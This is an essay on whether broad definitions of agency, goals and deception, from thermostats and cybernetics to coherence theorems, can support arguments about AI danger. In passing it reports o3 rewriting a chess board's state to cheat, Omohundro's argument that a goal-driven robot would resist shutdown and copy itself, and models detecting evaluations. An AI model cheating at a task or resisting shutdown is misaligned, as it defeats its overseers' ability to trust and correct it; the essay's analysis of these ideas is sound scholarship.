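# Agency, goals and deception in simple systems: are broad definitions still useful?

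## What is the dispute about simple systems, and what must these words do?

A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off. Traditional AI research defines an agent as an entity that perceives its environment and acts upon it. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) notes that a thermostat is an agent by this definition. Under some similarly broad definitions of "goal" and "deception", the thermostat also has the goal of keeping the room at about 20 degrees, and a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives the birds that avoid it.

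The usefulness of such definitions is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the worry in that field is about AI systems that pursue their own goals and mislead the people in charge of them. Critics object that if a thermostat counts as having a goal, learning that an AI system has one is no reason for alarm. Defenders reply that thermostats and advanced AI systems do have something in common, and that a definition covering both identifies it.

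The dispute is about how many systems a definition should cover. A *broad* definition covers simple systems such as thermostats. A *narrow* definition adds conditions that they fail, such as having beliefs or making plans. A *graded* definition uses a scale instead of a yes-or-no test. Kapoor and colleagues favour a scale for systems that run on language models. They consider a system more agentic if its environment is more complex, if it needs less supervision, or if it plans and uses tools.

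### The argument that rests on the definitions

Arguments for danger often follow this pattern:

1. This system satisfies the definition (of an agent, of a system with goals, of a deceiver).
2. Systems that satisfy the definition behave dangerously.
3. So this system will probably behave dangerously.

In one of the best-known arguments in the field, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) reasoned from a series of premises to the conclusion that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence, reduces those premises to two, that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic systems of that sort will seek power. Carlsmith listed muddled abstractions about agency among his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead.

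In an older and plainer example, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. Omohundro (2008) traced this behaviour to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems". In a talk from the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and however the system was built. The chess robot fits this definition. It can't play chess without power, so if it takes whatever actions best serve its chess, it will resist being turned off.

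The argument depends on more than the definition. Omohundro was describing what systems do "once they get sufficiently powerful", and he assumed they had at least some ability to model and reason about the future effects of their actions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes the robot a "rational" one that values winning as many games as possible. Step 2 depends heavily on these qualifications, and a thermostat has neither the power nor the ability to model anything. The qualifications are also easy to leave out. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) mentions only the goal of playing good chess and the fact that a robot plays none while it is off.

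Widening a definition makes step 1 easier and step 2 harder. Suppose every system that meets a narrow definition N also meets a broad definition B. Showing that a system meets N also shows that it meets B, and showing B alone probably takes less work, since nobody needs to look for beliefs or plans. But step 2 now covers more systems. If all B-systems are dangerous, then all N-systems are too, but the reverse does not follow, because any system that B adds could be a counterexample, and thermostats are.

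A defender can retreat from "all" to "most", and then the proportions matter. Imagine ten planning systems, six of them dangerous, and a broad definition that adds 990 harmless thermostats. If an observer knows only that a system belongs to the narrow class, the chance of danger is 60 per cent. If she knows only that it belongs to the broad class, the chance is 0.6 per cent. (Had the extra 990 systems been dangerous too, the share would have risen. What weakens the argument is the harmless company, and breadth does damage only so far as it brings such company in.)

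### Four systems to try the definitions on

The easiest way to see what each definition includes is to test them all on the same cases, such as a falling stone, a thermostat, a chess program and a language-model agent.

The stone reliably ends up on the ground, but nothing in it registers where the ground is, and if it lands on a ledge it stays there.

A thermostat registers changes in temperature. If someone opens a window in January, the heating comes on and the room may return to about 20 degrees. But the response is fixed, and nothing inside the device represents the window, tomorrow's weather or the heating bill.

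A typical chess program generates possible moves, works out the opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects. It compares options only by their consequences on the board.

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program that carries out some of that text as commands, such as searching the web, running code or editing a file. The program returns the results to the model, which produces the next command, and this repeats over many steps until the task is finished or something stops it.

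A chess program and a language-model agent given the same task may differ greatly in what they can do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which language-model agents played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 per cent of its games. Summerfield and colleagues are sceptical of many such reports but accept that o3 often cheated. An ordinary chess program could not have cheated this way, because altering the board's stored state is not one of the moves it considers.

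### Policies, utility functions and world histories

Three technical terms recur in the definitions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action for each situation it can meet. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave the switch as it is in between. A chess program's policy would be a list with one move for every position. The list is too long to write out, but the program computes each entry when the position comes up. Even the stone could be said to have a policy, with the same entry for every situation.

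A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to show which are better and by how much. In chess, a win might count 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The size of the gaps matters when outcomes are uncertain. To maximise *expected* utility, a player multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. A risky move that wins with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses scores 0.4, while a certain draw scores 0.5, so the player takes the draw. If a win instead counts 3 and a draw 1, as in a football league, the risky move scores 1.2 and the draw scores 1, so the player takes the risky move.

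A *world history* is the full sequence of states and actions over time. Two histories can both end with the room at 20 degrees and the heating off, even if the heater ran steadily in one and switched on and off nine times in the other. A utility function over final states must score them equally, but one over histories can score them differently, and can even reward the switching for its own sake. However, if there is no limit on which histories can score highly, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

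### Three complaints about broad definitions

Critics tend to run together three complaints that need different answers.

A definition may exclude nothing at all, which makes it *vacuous*: to learn that a system satisfies it is to learn nothing about the system. Take the proposal that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some utility function. The falling stone qualifies, thanks to the function that gives 1 to exactly what the stone did and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online essay, makes the same point about "every object in the universe". A definition like this makes step 1 free and step 2 hopeless. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lays out the reasoning, although her aim is to answer the people who use it against the case for AI risk. Not all behaviour threatens humanity,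 so a notion of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour cannot imply a threat. (By "goal-directed" Grace means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.)

Other definitions exclude many systems but are still too broad to support the conclusion. Suppose a system has a goal if it selects actions because they are likely to bring about some outcome. The stone then has no goal, but an ordinary chess program does. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht, argues against Omohundro that having such a goal does not imply that the program will guard its off switch. The programmers define the space of possibilities that the program searches, and its goal has a meaning only inside that space, which contains bishops and pawns but no power cable. The post concedes that a program with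 a wider search space might well find the tactics Omohundro feared, but says that appealing to such a program begs the question.

That reply works against anyone who infers "resists shutdown" directly from "has a goal", but it does not apply to the robot Omohundro described, which acts in the world and models the effects of its actions. Both systems have the goal of winning at chess, so the goal alone cannot explain why one of them is dangerous. The danger also depends on how much of the world the system can affect and model. This wider reach is no longer merely hypothetical, since a language-model agent with access to the game's files already has options beyond the board.

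The remaining complaint is that some words have a thin sense and a thick one, and when a system satisfies the thin sense, readers draw a conclusion that only the thick sense would support. Summerfield and colleagues give an example from language model research. Experimenters showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the experimenters concluded that models often "know" when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts doesn't require a model to grasp its own situation. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

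"Agent" can mislead in the same way. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Agency is not a natural kind* compares the broad sense used in AI textbooks with ethical, financial and psychological senses, and doubts that they refer to one concept. Calling a thermostat an agent misleads hardly anyone, because people know what thermostats do. The word is riskier for an unfamiliar AI system, because people may assume the system has human-like foresight and ambition.

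Each problem has a different remedy. Someone with a vacuous definition has to restrict it. Someone whose definition is only too weak can keep it and either add a premise, for instance about planning or the range of available actions, or settle for a more modest conclusion. If the problem is that the word changes meaning between steps 1 and 2, the definition may be fine as long as both steps use the word in the same way.

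### What a useful definition does

People may define "agent" as they like, but some definitions are more useful in an argument than others. A useful definition distinguishes between cases, supports predictions and can be tested.

A useful definition must do more than separate cases. "Weighs more than a kilogram" would sort most collections of objects quite cleanly, but the line would be arbitrary. Carlsmith chose his definition to suit his argument, so that it would pick out the kind of thinking to which reasons for gaining power would apply. He required that a system make plans from a model of the world and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't meet this condition, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, does. He stressed planning partly because people find it natural to say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep the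 house warm and much less natural to say that it is planning to.

A definition supports predictions if an observer who applies it learns something she did not need to know in order to apply it. The *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes, roughly, that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to model it is as a maximiser of expected utility. One reader objected that to find out whether a proposed AI system qualifies, an observer would have to work out how it behaves. She could then already say whether it would deceive people, so classifying it as goal-directed would save her no effort. The classification is more useful for a thermostat, because anyone who knows that the device regulates temperature can predict what it will do when a window opens, without examining its mechanism.

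To test whether a system meets a definition, people must say in advance what would show that it doesn't. Summerfield and colleagues draw a warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The researchers had no agreed standard for what would count as language and no simpler explanation they were trying to rule out, and they trusted themselves to recognise language when they saw it. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, eventually analysed the recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. He also asked whether apes had simply learned that making many signs brought food or tickling sooner. Nim's most famous "sentence", 16 signs long, consisted of repeated demands for an orange and had no syntax.

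A definition is rarely both easy to apply and informative. Anyone can check that a thermostat senses and acts, but very little follows from that. Much more would follow if a system were found to make plans, but Carlsmith expressly declined to assume that this would be easy to discover. He wrote that a system like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might do something like planning as it produces text, and that one might not be able to tell from the text whether it does.

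## Why would anyone say that a thermostat has a goal?

In 1917, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* discussed the idea that thermostats and steam-engine governors act purposively. Perry provisionally proposed a narrower definition, in which an action has a purpose if it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. This excludes thermostats, because they expect nothing. The case for a broader definition begins with people who dropped the requirement of expectation and kept the rest of Perry's definition.

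### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose by looking only at an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. The essay grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

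They defined "behaviour" as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and then narrowed it in stages. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They described a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The most important stage here is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next, so that its action tends to reduce that distance.

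A falling stone does not count as purposeful, because its behaviour is passive. Many machines don't count either. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose, and a clock runs in an orderly way but not towards a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. It does not mention thermostats, but a thermostat together with its boiler fits the paper's description well. The boiler supplies the energy, and the gap between the measured temperature and the setting determines whether the boiler runs.

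They further divided the feedback class by how much prediction the behavior involves. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes higher-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The thermostat belongs with the amoeba, so even this very broad definition came with a scale that put cats and people well above thermostats.

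The concept was also useful in science. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects itself too strongly will overshoot, swing back too far, and miss by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Whether or not they were right about the cerebellum, the inference was reasonable because it relied only on what follows from having feedback, which the machine and the patient both have.

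Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that the definition of behaviour covers even a static object if the things around it move, so a lamp post beside a busy road "behaves". He also complained that "correlation" was never defined. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they are mutually related, and almost any outcome involves such a relationship. For example, a firework that burns its own fuel and lands on a greenhouse has reached a definite spatial relation to the greenhouse. Taylor doubted that anyone could single out the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

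The lamp post objection is weak. Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves called "behaviour" too extensive to be useful without further adjectives, and a lamp post's behaviour is not active. The objection about correlation is stronger, and they had half conceded it in advance by calling their definition of purposeful behaviour "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". Requiring feedback answers much of this objection, since the firework receives no signal from the greenhouse and would have come down in the same spot if the greenhouse had been elsewhere. But the requirement creates another problem, because a man can search a dark room for matches that aren't there, and his search plainly has a purpose even though no signal from the matches can be guiding it.

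Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes their best example, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sensors and controls.

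For the man on the road, it makes very little difference at that moment, because he can predict in either case that the car will turn when he turns. It matters once he climbs over a wall. A human driver may then get out or wait for him at the next gate, while a simple steering mechanism that has lost its signal may do neither. In his own account, given in a rejoinder, Taylor required a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour would bring it about. A driver with that desire and some beliefs about walls and gates has other options when the first one fails.

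### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats as well. McCarthy (1979) distinguished between *legitimate* and *useful* ascriptions in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. Saying that a machine believes something is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

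*7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (gigasquid, 2012) uses this approach to attribute three beliefs to a simple thermostat: the room is too hot, the room is too cold, and the room is OK. It also attributes one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK. If the thermostat switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21, each belief matches one of the three temperature ranges.

McCarthy's reasons for talking like this mostly concern bigger machines. An engineer with the complete listing of a program can in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. But she usually can't observe the program's exact state, and a full simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. She may find a fault faster by first asking what false belief the program has, then looking for the code that produced it. McCarthy wanted to know when someone might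 legitimately say that a reservation system knows he wants to go to Boston and can give him a ticket, but won't.

John McCarthy used the thermostat as an example because it is an easy case. He wrote that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known. The thermostat is therefore practice for those harder cases.

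Two features of McCarthy's proposal stop it from being vacuous. First, a mental quality ascribed to a machine has to distinguish its present state from other states it might be in, or from the states of other machines. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" does this because it is true only some of the time. "The stone believes it should fall" would always be true if it were ever true, so we learn nothing from it about the stone's present state. Second, McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time. A machine can have beliefs about temperature without having beliefs about its beliefs, love or a sense of humour. He refused to answer critics who insisted that a machine must "also" do something else before it could have any mental quality.

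He proposed criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine's states, because he did not think that one formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine in every environment. In his notation, β(W, M, B) means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W, where B specifies which sentences the machine believes in each state. "Good" means that the assignment agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false. For example, if sunlight falls on the thermometer in a cold room, then under a good assignment the thermostat wrongly believes that the room is too hot.

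The appeal to "our ideas" exposed McCarthy's view to criticism from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) treats McCarthy's remark about thermostats as evidence of a serious mistake. Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that this fact is a counterexample to any theory that denies it. On his view, beliefs can be firm or hesitant, rational or superstitious, and nothing in a thermostat can be any of these. In a later book, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and admiring his courage in naming three.

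Searle's starting point assumes what is in dispute, which weakens it as an argument against McCarthy. But Searle can find some support in McCarthy's own test of legitimacy. If someone says that Anna believes the room is too cold, a listener can expect her to look for a jumper, close a window, agree when a guest complains, or decide that she can put up with it. If someone says the same of a thermostat, the listener can expect only that the heating will come on. So the statement expresses only a small part of the information about a thermostat that it expresses about a person. McCarthy could reply that this part is enough for a small belief, which is fair as long as nobody later relies on the missing information.

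### A cooperative light switch

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist who wanted to program machines in terms of beliefs and commitments, took up the same problem in *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993). He observed that a light switch can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so whenever it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. This description is accurate about what the switch will do, but we gain nothing from it, because anyone who understands the mechanism already has a simpler account.

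Shoham's switch is a harder case than the thermostat for defenders of broad definitions. The switch has no feedback, so it would fail the 1943 test, yet it can still be described in terms of belief and desire. Evidently, a system needs very little to fit that description. Shoham concluded that the description becomes worth using as systems become too complicated for a mechanical account to be practical.

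*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives the traditional definition of an agent as anything that can be *viewed* as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Russell and Norvig similarly warn that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and everything else. They note that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

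The definition is meant to organise design work, not to serve as the first step in an argument about danger. Someone building a heating controller has to decide what it can sense, what it can do, what surroundings it must cope with, and how to score its performance (perhaps by minutes near the chosen temperature, minus a penalty for fuel use). She can then ask which program would score well. The same scheme works equally well for a chess program or a taxi, and this breadth is an advantage because a designer wants one set of questions for all of them. The score belongs to the designer to begin with, and a later section discusses whether the goal does too.

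### From the thermostat to a believer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most developed case for broad definitions in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He began with three ways of predicting what something will do.

From the *physical stance*, a person predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In an old thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact. From the *design stance*, she ignores the metal and assumes that the thermostat works as designed, so she predicts that it will switch the heating on when the temperature falls below the setting. From the *intentional stance*, she works out what beliefs and desires the thing ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

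Nobody could predict a chess program's next move by following the electrical currents in the processor, and few people could do it by reading the code. But a competent player who assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules can rule out most of the legal moves at once. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in quantity, the system is a believer in the full sense, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* believes. He recognised that this could admit absurd cases. For example, a lectern might be a perfectly rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does exactly what such a being would do, but Dennett excluded it because the strategy yields no predictions about lecterns that people didn't already have. Later researchers took up the question of how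 to make that standard precise, which a later section discusses.

A thermostat is only a slightly better candidate for having a goal than the lectern, and Dennett asked what it lacks. The control unit inside could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Its internal states amount to "too much", "too little" and "enough" of something, and are hardly about temperature.

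Dennett then imagined improving the device in stages. It gets a second way of finding out about the cold, such as a camera that can recognise people huddled and shivering. People can tell it that they are cold. It learns some geography, so that it can infer from being in Winnipeg in December that the weather is probably bad. It chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable supplier and checks the draught-proofing round the windows. Each addition gives its internal states more causes and more effects, and makes it harder to treat those states as being about anything other than the warmth of this house. The improved device would be useless if it were connected to a water tank. By the end, it has something that most people would happily call a picture of its surroundings. Dennett argues that there is no magic moment at which a mere regulator turned into a system that really represents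 the world.

### A desire to switch at a threshold

Even if a thermostat has some sort of desire, it isn't obvious what it desires. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg adopt Dennett's approach and count the thermostat as a very specialised agent. They argue that its only desire is to send a signal to the air conditioning if its thermometer registers a certain temperature. If it wanted the room to be comfortable, it would be stupid not to close the blinds on a hot afternoon. If the sun shines on the thermometer and the cooling comes on in a cool room, McCarthy would say the thermostat has a false belief, whereas for Jebari and Lundborg it has done exactly what it desired.

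They call such desires unproductive. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it generates a desire to eat the salad. On their account, AlphaZero desires only to arrange the pieces on its board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play. They therefore argue that an AI system with only unproductive desires cannot turn itself into a general agent, because it can derive new desires only from the ones it has, and a narrow desire never yields a broader one.

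In a reply, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that vacuum-cleaning robots aren't trying to clean rooms, but drew the opposite conclusion about how to use words like "desire". He argued that if a robot only "desires" to follow certain instructions, talk of desire adds nothing and the design stance is enough. In his view, a usage that allows such desires would also let us say that a rock has the goal of behaving like a rock.

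Jebari and Lundborg exclude the rock by ascribing beliefs and desires only when doing so supports successful predictions. Their thermostat probably fails this test too, because "it desires to send the signal at 25 degrees" supports no prediction that "it sends the signal at 25 degrees" does not. Their definition of desire raises another problem. They say that to desire something is to be disposed to take *whatever* actions one believes likely to bring it about, but if the wire to the air conditioning breaks, the thermostat has no other action to take and no belief about wires. McCarthy instead gave the thermostat a desire about the room, which at least explains why people made the device and what counts as a fault in it.

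Ngo regarded this part of the disagreement as mainly verbal. He thought the claim about new desires was the serious mistake, because training can create them. A program learning to play the video game StarCraft starts with no desire to win and ends up with one, in whatever sense of "desire" one likes. The new desire comes from the changes training makes to the program, not from an earlier desire. We can't learn whether a system in training is about to acquire a productive desire by calling the thermostat's desire unproductive.

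### What the continuity argument proves

One reader of Ngo's reply still found the distinction useful. He compared a robot whose code makes it twitch with a robot that wants to twitch and tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it. A spectator might see no difference for several minutes. But only the second robot has a reason to protect its battery, and the reader said he would fear instrumental goals (things pursued because they help to reach another goal) only in that one. If there is a continuum between the two, he suggested, it may help to speak of goals at both ends. Another commenter answered that the continuum could just as well run from having no goal to having one, and the first reader largely conceded the point.

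He was right to, because a continuum doesn't settle what to call its lower end. Suppose someone argues that Dennett's fully equipped heating system has beliefs, that no single improvement created them, and that the plain thermostat must therefore have beliefs too. An opponent can start from the plain thermostat instead, and argue that it has no beliefs, that no single improvement creates them, and that the fully equipped system therefore has none. Both arguments use the same reasoning, so that reasoning can't show which conclusion is true. One system could also have beliefs and the other lack them, even if no single improvement marks the change.

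The argument of Dennett, the leading defender of broad definitions, does not depend on the bad inference. He said that simple and complex systems differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding how a simple one is organised helps very little in understanding a human being. This seriously limits what anyone can infer about advanced AI from thermostats.

The argument does succeed against people who think goals require a special ingredient. Anyone who says a system can't have goals because it is only a program, or only a feedback mechanism, has to explain which of the heating system's improvements a program could not achieve, or why all of them together would not be enough. Searle accepted that he had to explain this, and argued that no program could produce real understanding merely by being a program. Without such an argument, it isn't reassuring to call a system "only a more complicated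 thermostat", because enough complications produce a device that shops for fuel. Engineers also shouldn't expect a clear signal when a system passes from one kind to the other.

An observer can predict what a system will do far better from its position on the continuum than from the mere fact that it is on the continuum. If the boiler breaks down, the plain thermostat keeps sending the signal for heat until someone notices, while Dennett's improved version may well call a plumber, if it has a telephone line and some knowledge of plumbers.

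## Does a definition that every behaviour satisfies say anything?

Shoham's light switch can be described as an agent with beliefs and desires, but nobody learned anything by describing it that way. The same problem arises if we say that a system has a goal when it maximises the expected value of some utility function, although this definition looks far more exact. Many people in AI safety found it natural for advanced AI because a family of results called the coherence arguments seems to show that any sufficiently rational agent meets it.

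A coherence argument starts with an agent whose preferences break some rule of consistency, and shows how the agent can lose by its own standards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If she holds an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another penny to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get an apple back. She is now three pennies poorer and has the fruit she started with.

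The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns choices between lotteries. It assumes four axioms about an agent's preferences. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). No outcome is infinitely better or worse than the others (continuity, roughly), and mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries doesn't reverse her preference between them (independence). If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

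This is a real restriction if the outcomes are, say, sums of money. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. No utilities for the three sums can produce both choices. If u(x) is the utility of x million pounds, the first choice requires 0.11 u(1) to be greater than 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

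But a person who makes both choices can defend them by saying that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is much worse than getting nothing after a long shot, so the two are different outcomes. The theorem rules out less behaviour as she is allowed to divide outcomes more finely.

### A robot that twitches

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, took this to its limit. He was opposing an argument he used to hear often and later set out in the discussion under Grace's essay. According to that argument, a superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the axioms. We can therefore model it as maximising expected utility, so it will seek resources and power and kill us all.

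Shah objects that we can model anything that way, by the same construction that gave the falling stone a goal. His version assigns utility at each step. He takes a system's complete policy and defines a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system then scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less.

One reader pointed out that this function needs a small repair. Suppose a controller's policy is to burn out its own heater on the third step, which ends its run with a total of 3 points. If it spared the heater, it would lose one point but then collect many more, so the policy would no longer score highest. The repair is to give no points on any step after the system departs from its policy. Shah replied that he had been assuming a process that never ends, where the problem does not arise.

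He gave three examples of systems that maximise expected utility in this sense but are not goal-directed in the ordinary sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot the way a trader might exploit the woman with the apple, because it is hard to say that the robot prefers anything.

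One objection is that such systems are stupid, while the worry is about superintelligent ones. Shah answered that a system could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but not use its predictions to choose actions. He agreed that nobody would build such a system, but an argument that depends on this relies on a fact about the people who build AI systems rather than on the theorem.

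The same construction undermines a familiar warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others is slightly wrong if it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, but the worst result of that mistake is a sore toe. The warning is more plausible for utility functions that get a high-level concept wrong, such as what makes a human life go well, but those are a very unusual subset of all possible utility functions.

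Shah objected to inferring that a system is goal-directed merely because some utility function fits its behaviour. He still expected a system that contains an *explicit* utility function and calculates with it to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

### Eight controllers

A controller senses whether a room is cold, right or hot, and in each case switches the heat on or off, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. If utility functions can be defined over histories, each of the eight is optimal for some utility function, including the policy that turns the heat off in a cold room and on in a hot one. A definition that requires only optimality for some such function therefore excludes none of them.

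Now suppose that the temperature has five levels, with cold at level 2, right at level 3 and hot at level 4. Switching the heat on raises the temperature by one level, and switching it off lowers it by one. Suppose also that utility depends only on the next temperature, that it rises up to a single favourite level and falls after it, and that there are no ties. Only four policies can then be optimal.

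| Cold | Right | Hot | A single-peaked utility (levels 1 to 5) that makes it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| on | on | off | 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 |
| on | off | off | 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 |
| off | off | off | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| on | off | on | none |
| off | on | off | none |
| off | on | on | none |
| off | off | on | none |

Suppose the controller turns the heat off when the room is right. It must then prefer level 2 to level 4, so its favourite level is 3 or lower. Each step above level 3 is further from that favourite, so the controller must also prefer level 3 to level 5 and turn the heat off in a hot room. By the same reasoning, a controller that turns the heat off in a cold room must also turn it off when the room is right or hot.

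Under the restricted definition, an observer who sees the controller switch off in a room at the right temperature can predict that it will also switch off in a hot room, even if she has never seen it in one. Under the unrestricted definition, she can't predict anything about hot rooms from the same observation.

It is tempting to credit the change from histories to temperatures, but in this example that change does nothing by itself. Without the single peak, a controller could have the utilities 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, which favour extremes. It would then turn the heat off in a cold room and a right one, and on in a hot one. All eight policies come back. They also come back if ties are allowed, because a controller that is indifferent between all temperatures acts optimally whatever it does. The content came from limiting what the controller could want, and nothing in the theorem supplied that limit.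 (An engineer would supply it at once, because she knows what people want from heating.)

### Which outcomes count as the same?

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asked whether anyone could supply a suitable limit for agents in general. He compared preferences over states of the world at one moment with preferences over whole histories, using a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in, but if she cares about histories, she may have wanted the round trip itself.

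Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument Ngo was examining, used this kind of circular travel as an example of incoherence, so he evidently had states in mind. But no theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and people often don't. Ngo imagined an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not be enough to determine whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. The musician would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

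Restricting preferences to states therefore excludes reasonable goals. It also fails to show that the traveller's choices are inconsistent, because she never returns to exactly the same state. She comes home older and with memories of Berkeley. If those differences may matter to her, then her three choices were between different things and cannot conflict. The axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about such differences, though people normally ignore them. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind, even though the second ice cream comes with the memory of having refused the first.

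The table of controllers also depends on ignoring details. It groups all cold moments together, but a controller whose preferences depended on the day could heat a cold room on Mondays and cool it on Tuesdays without being inconsistent.

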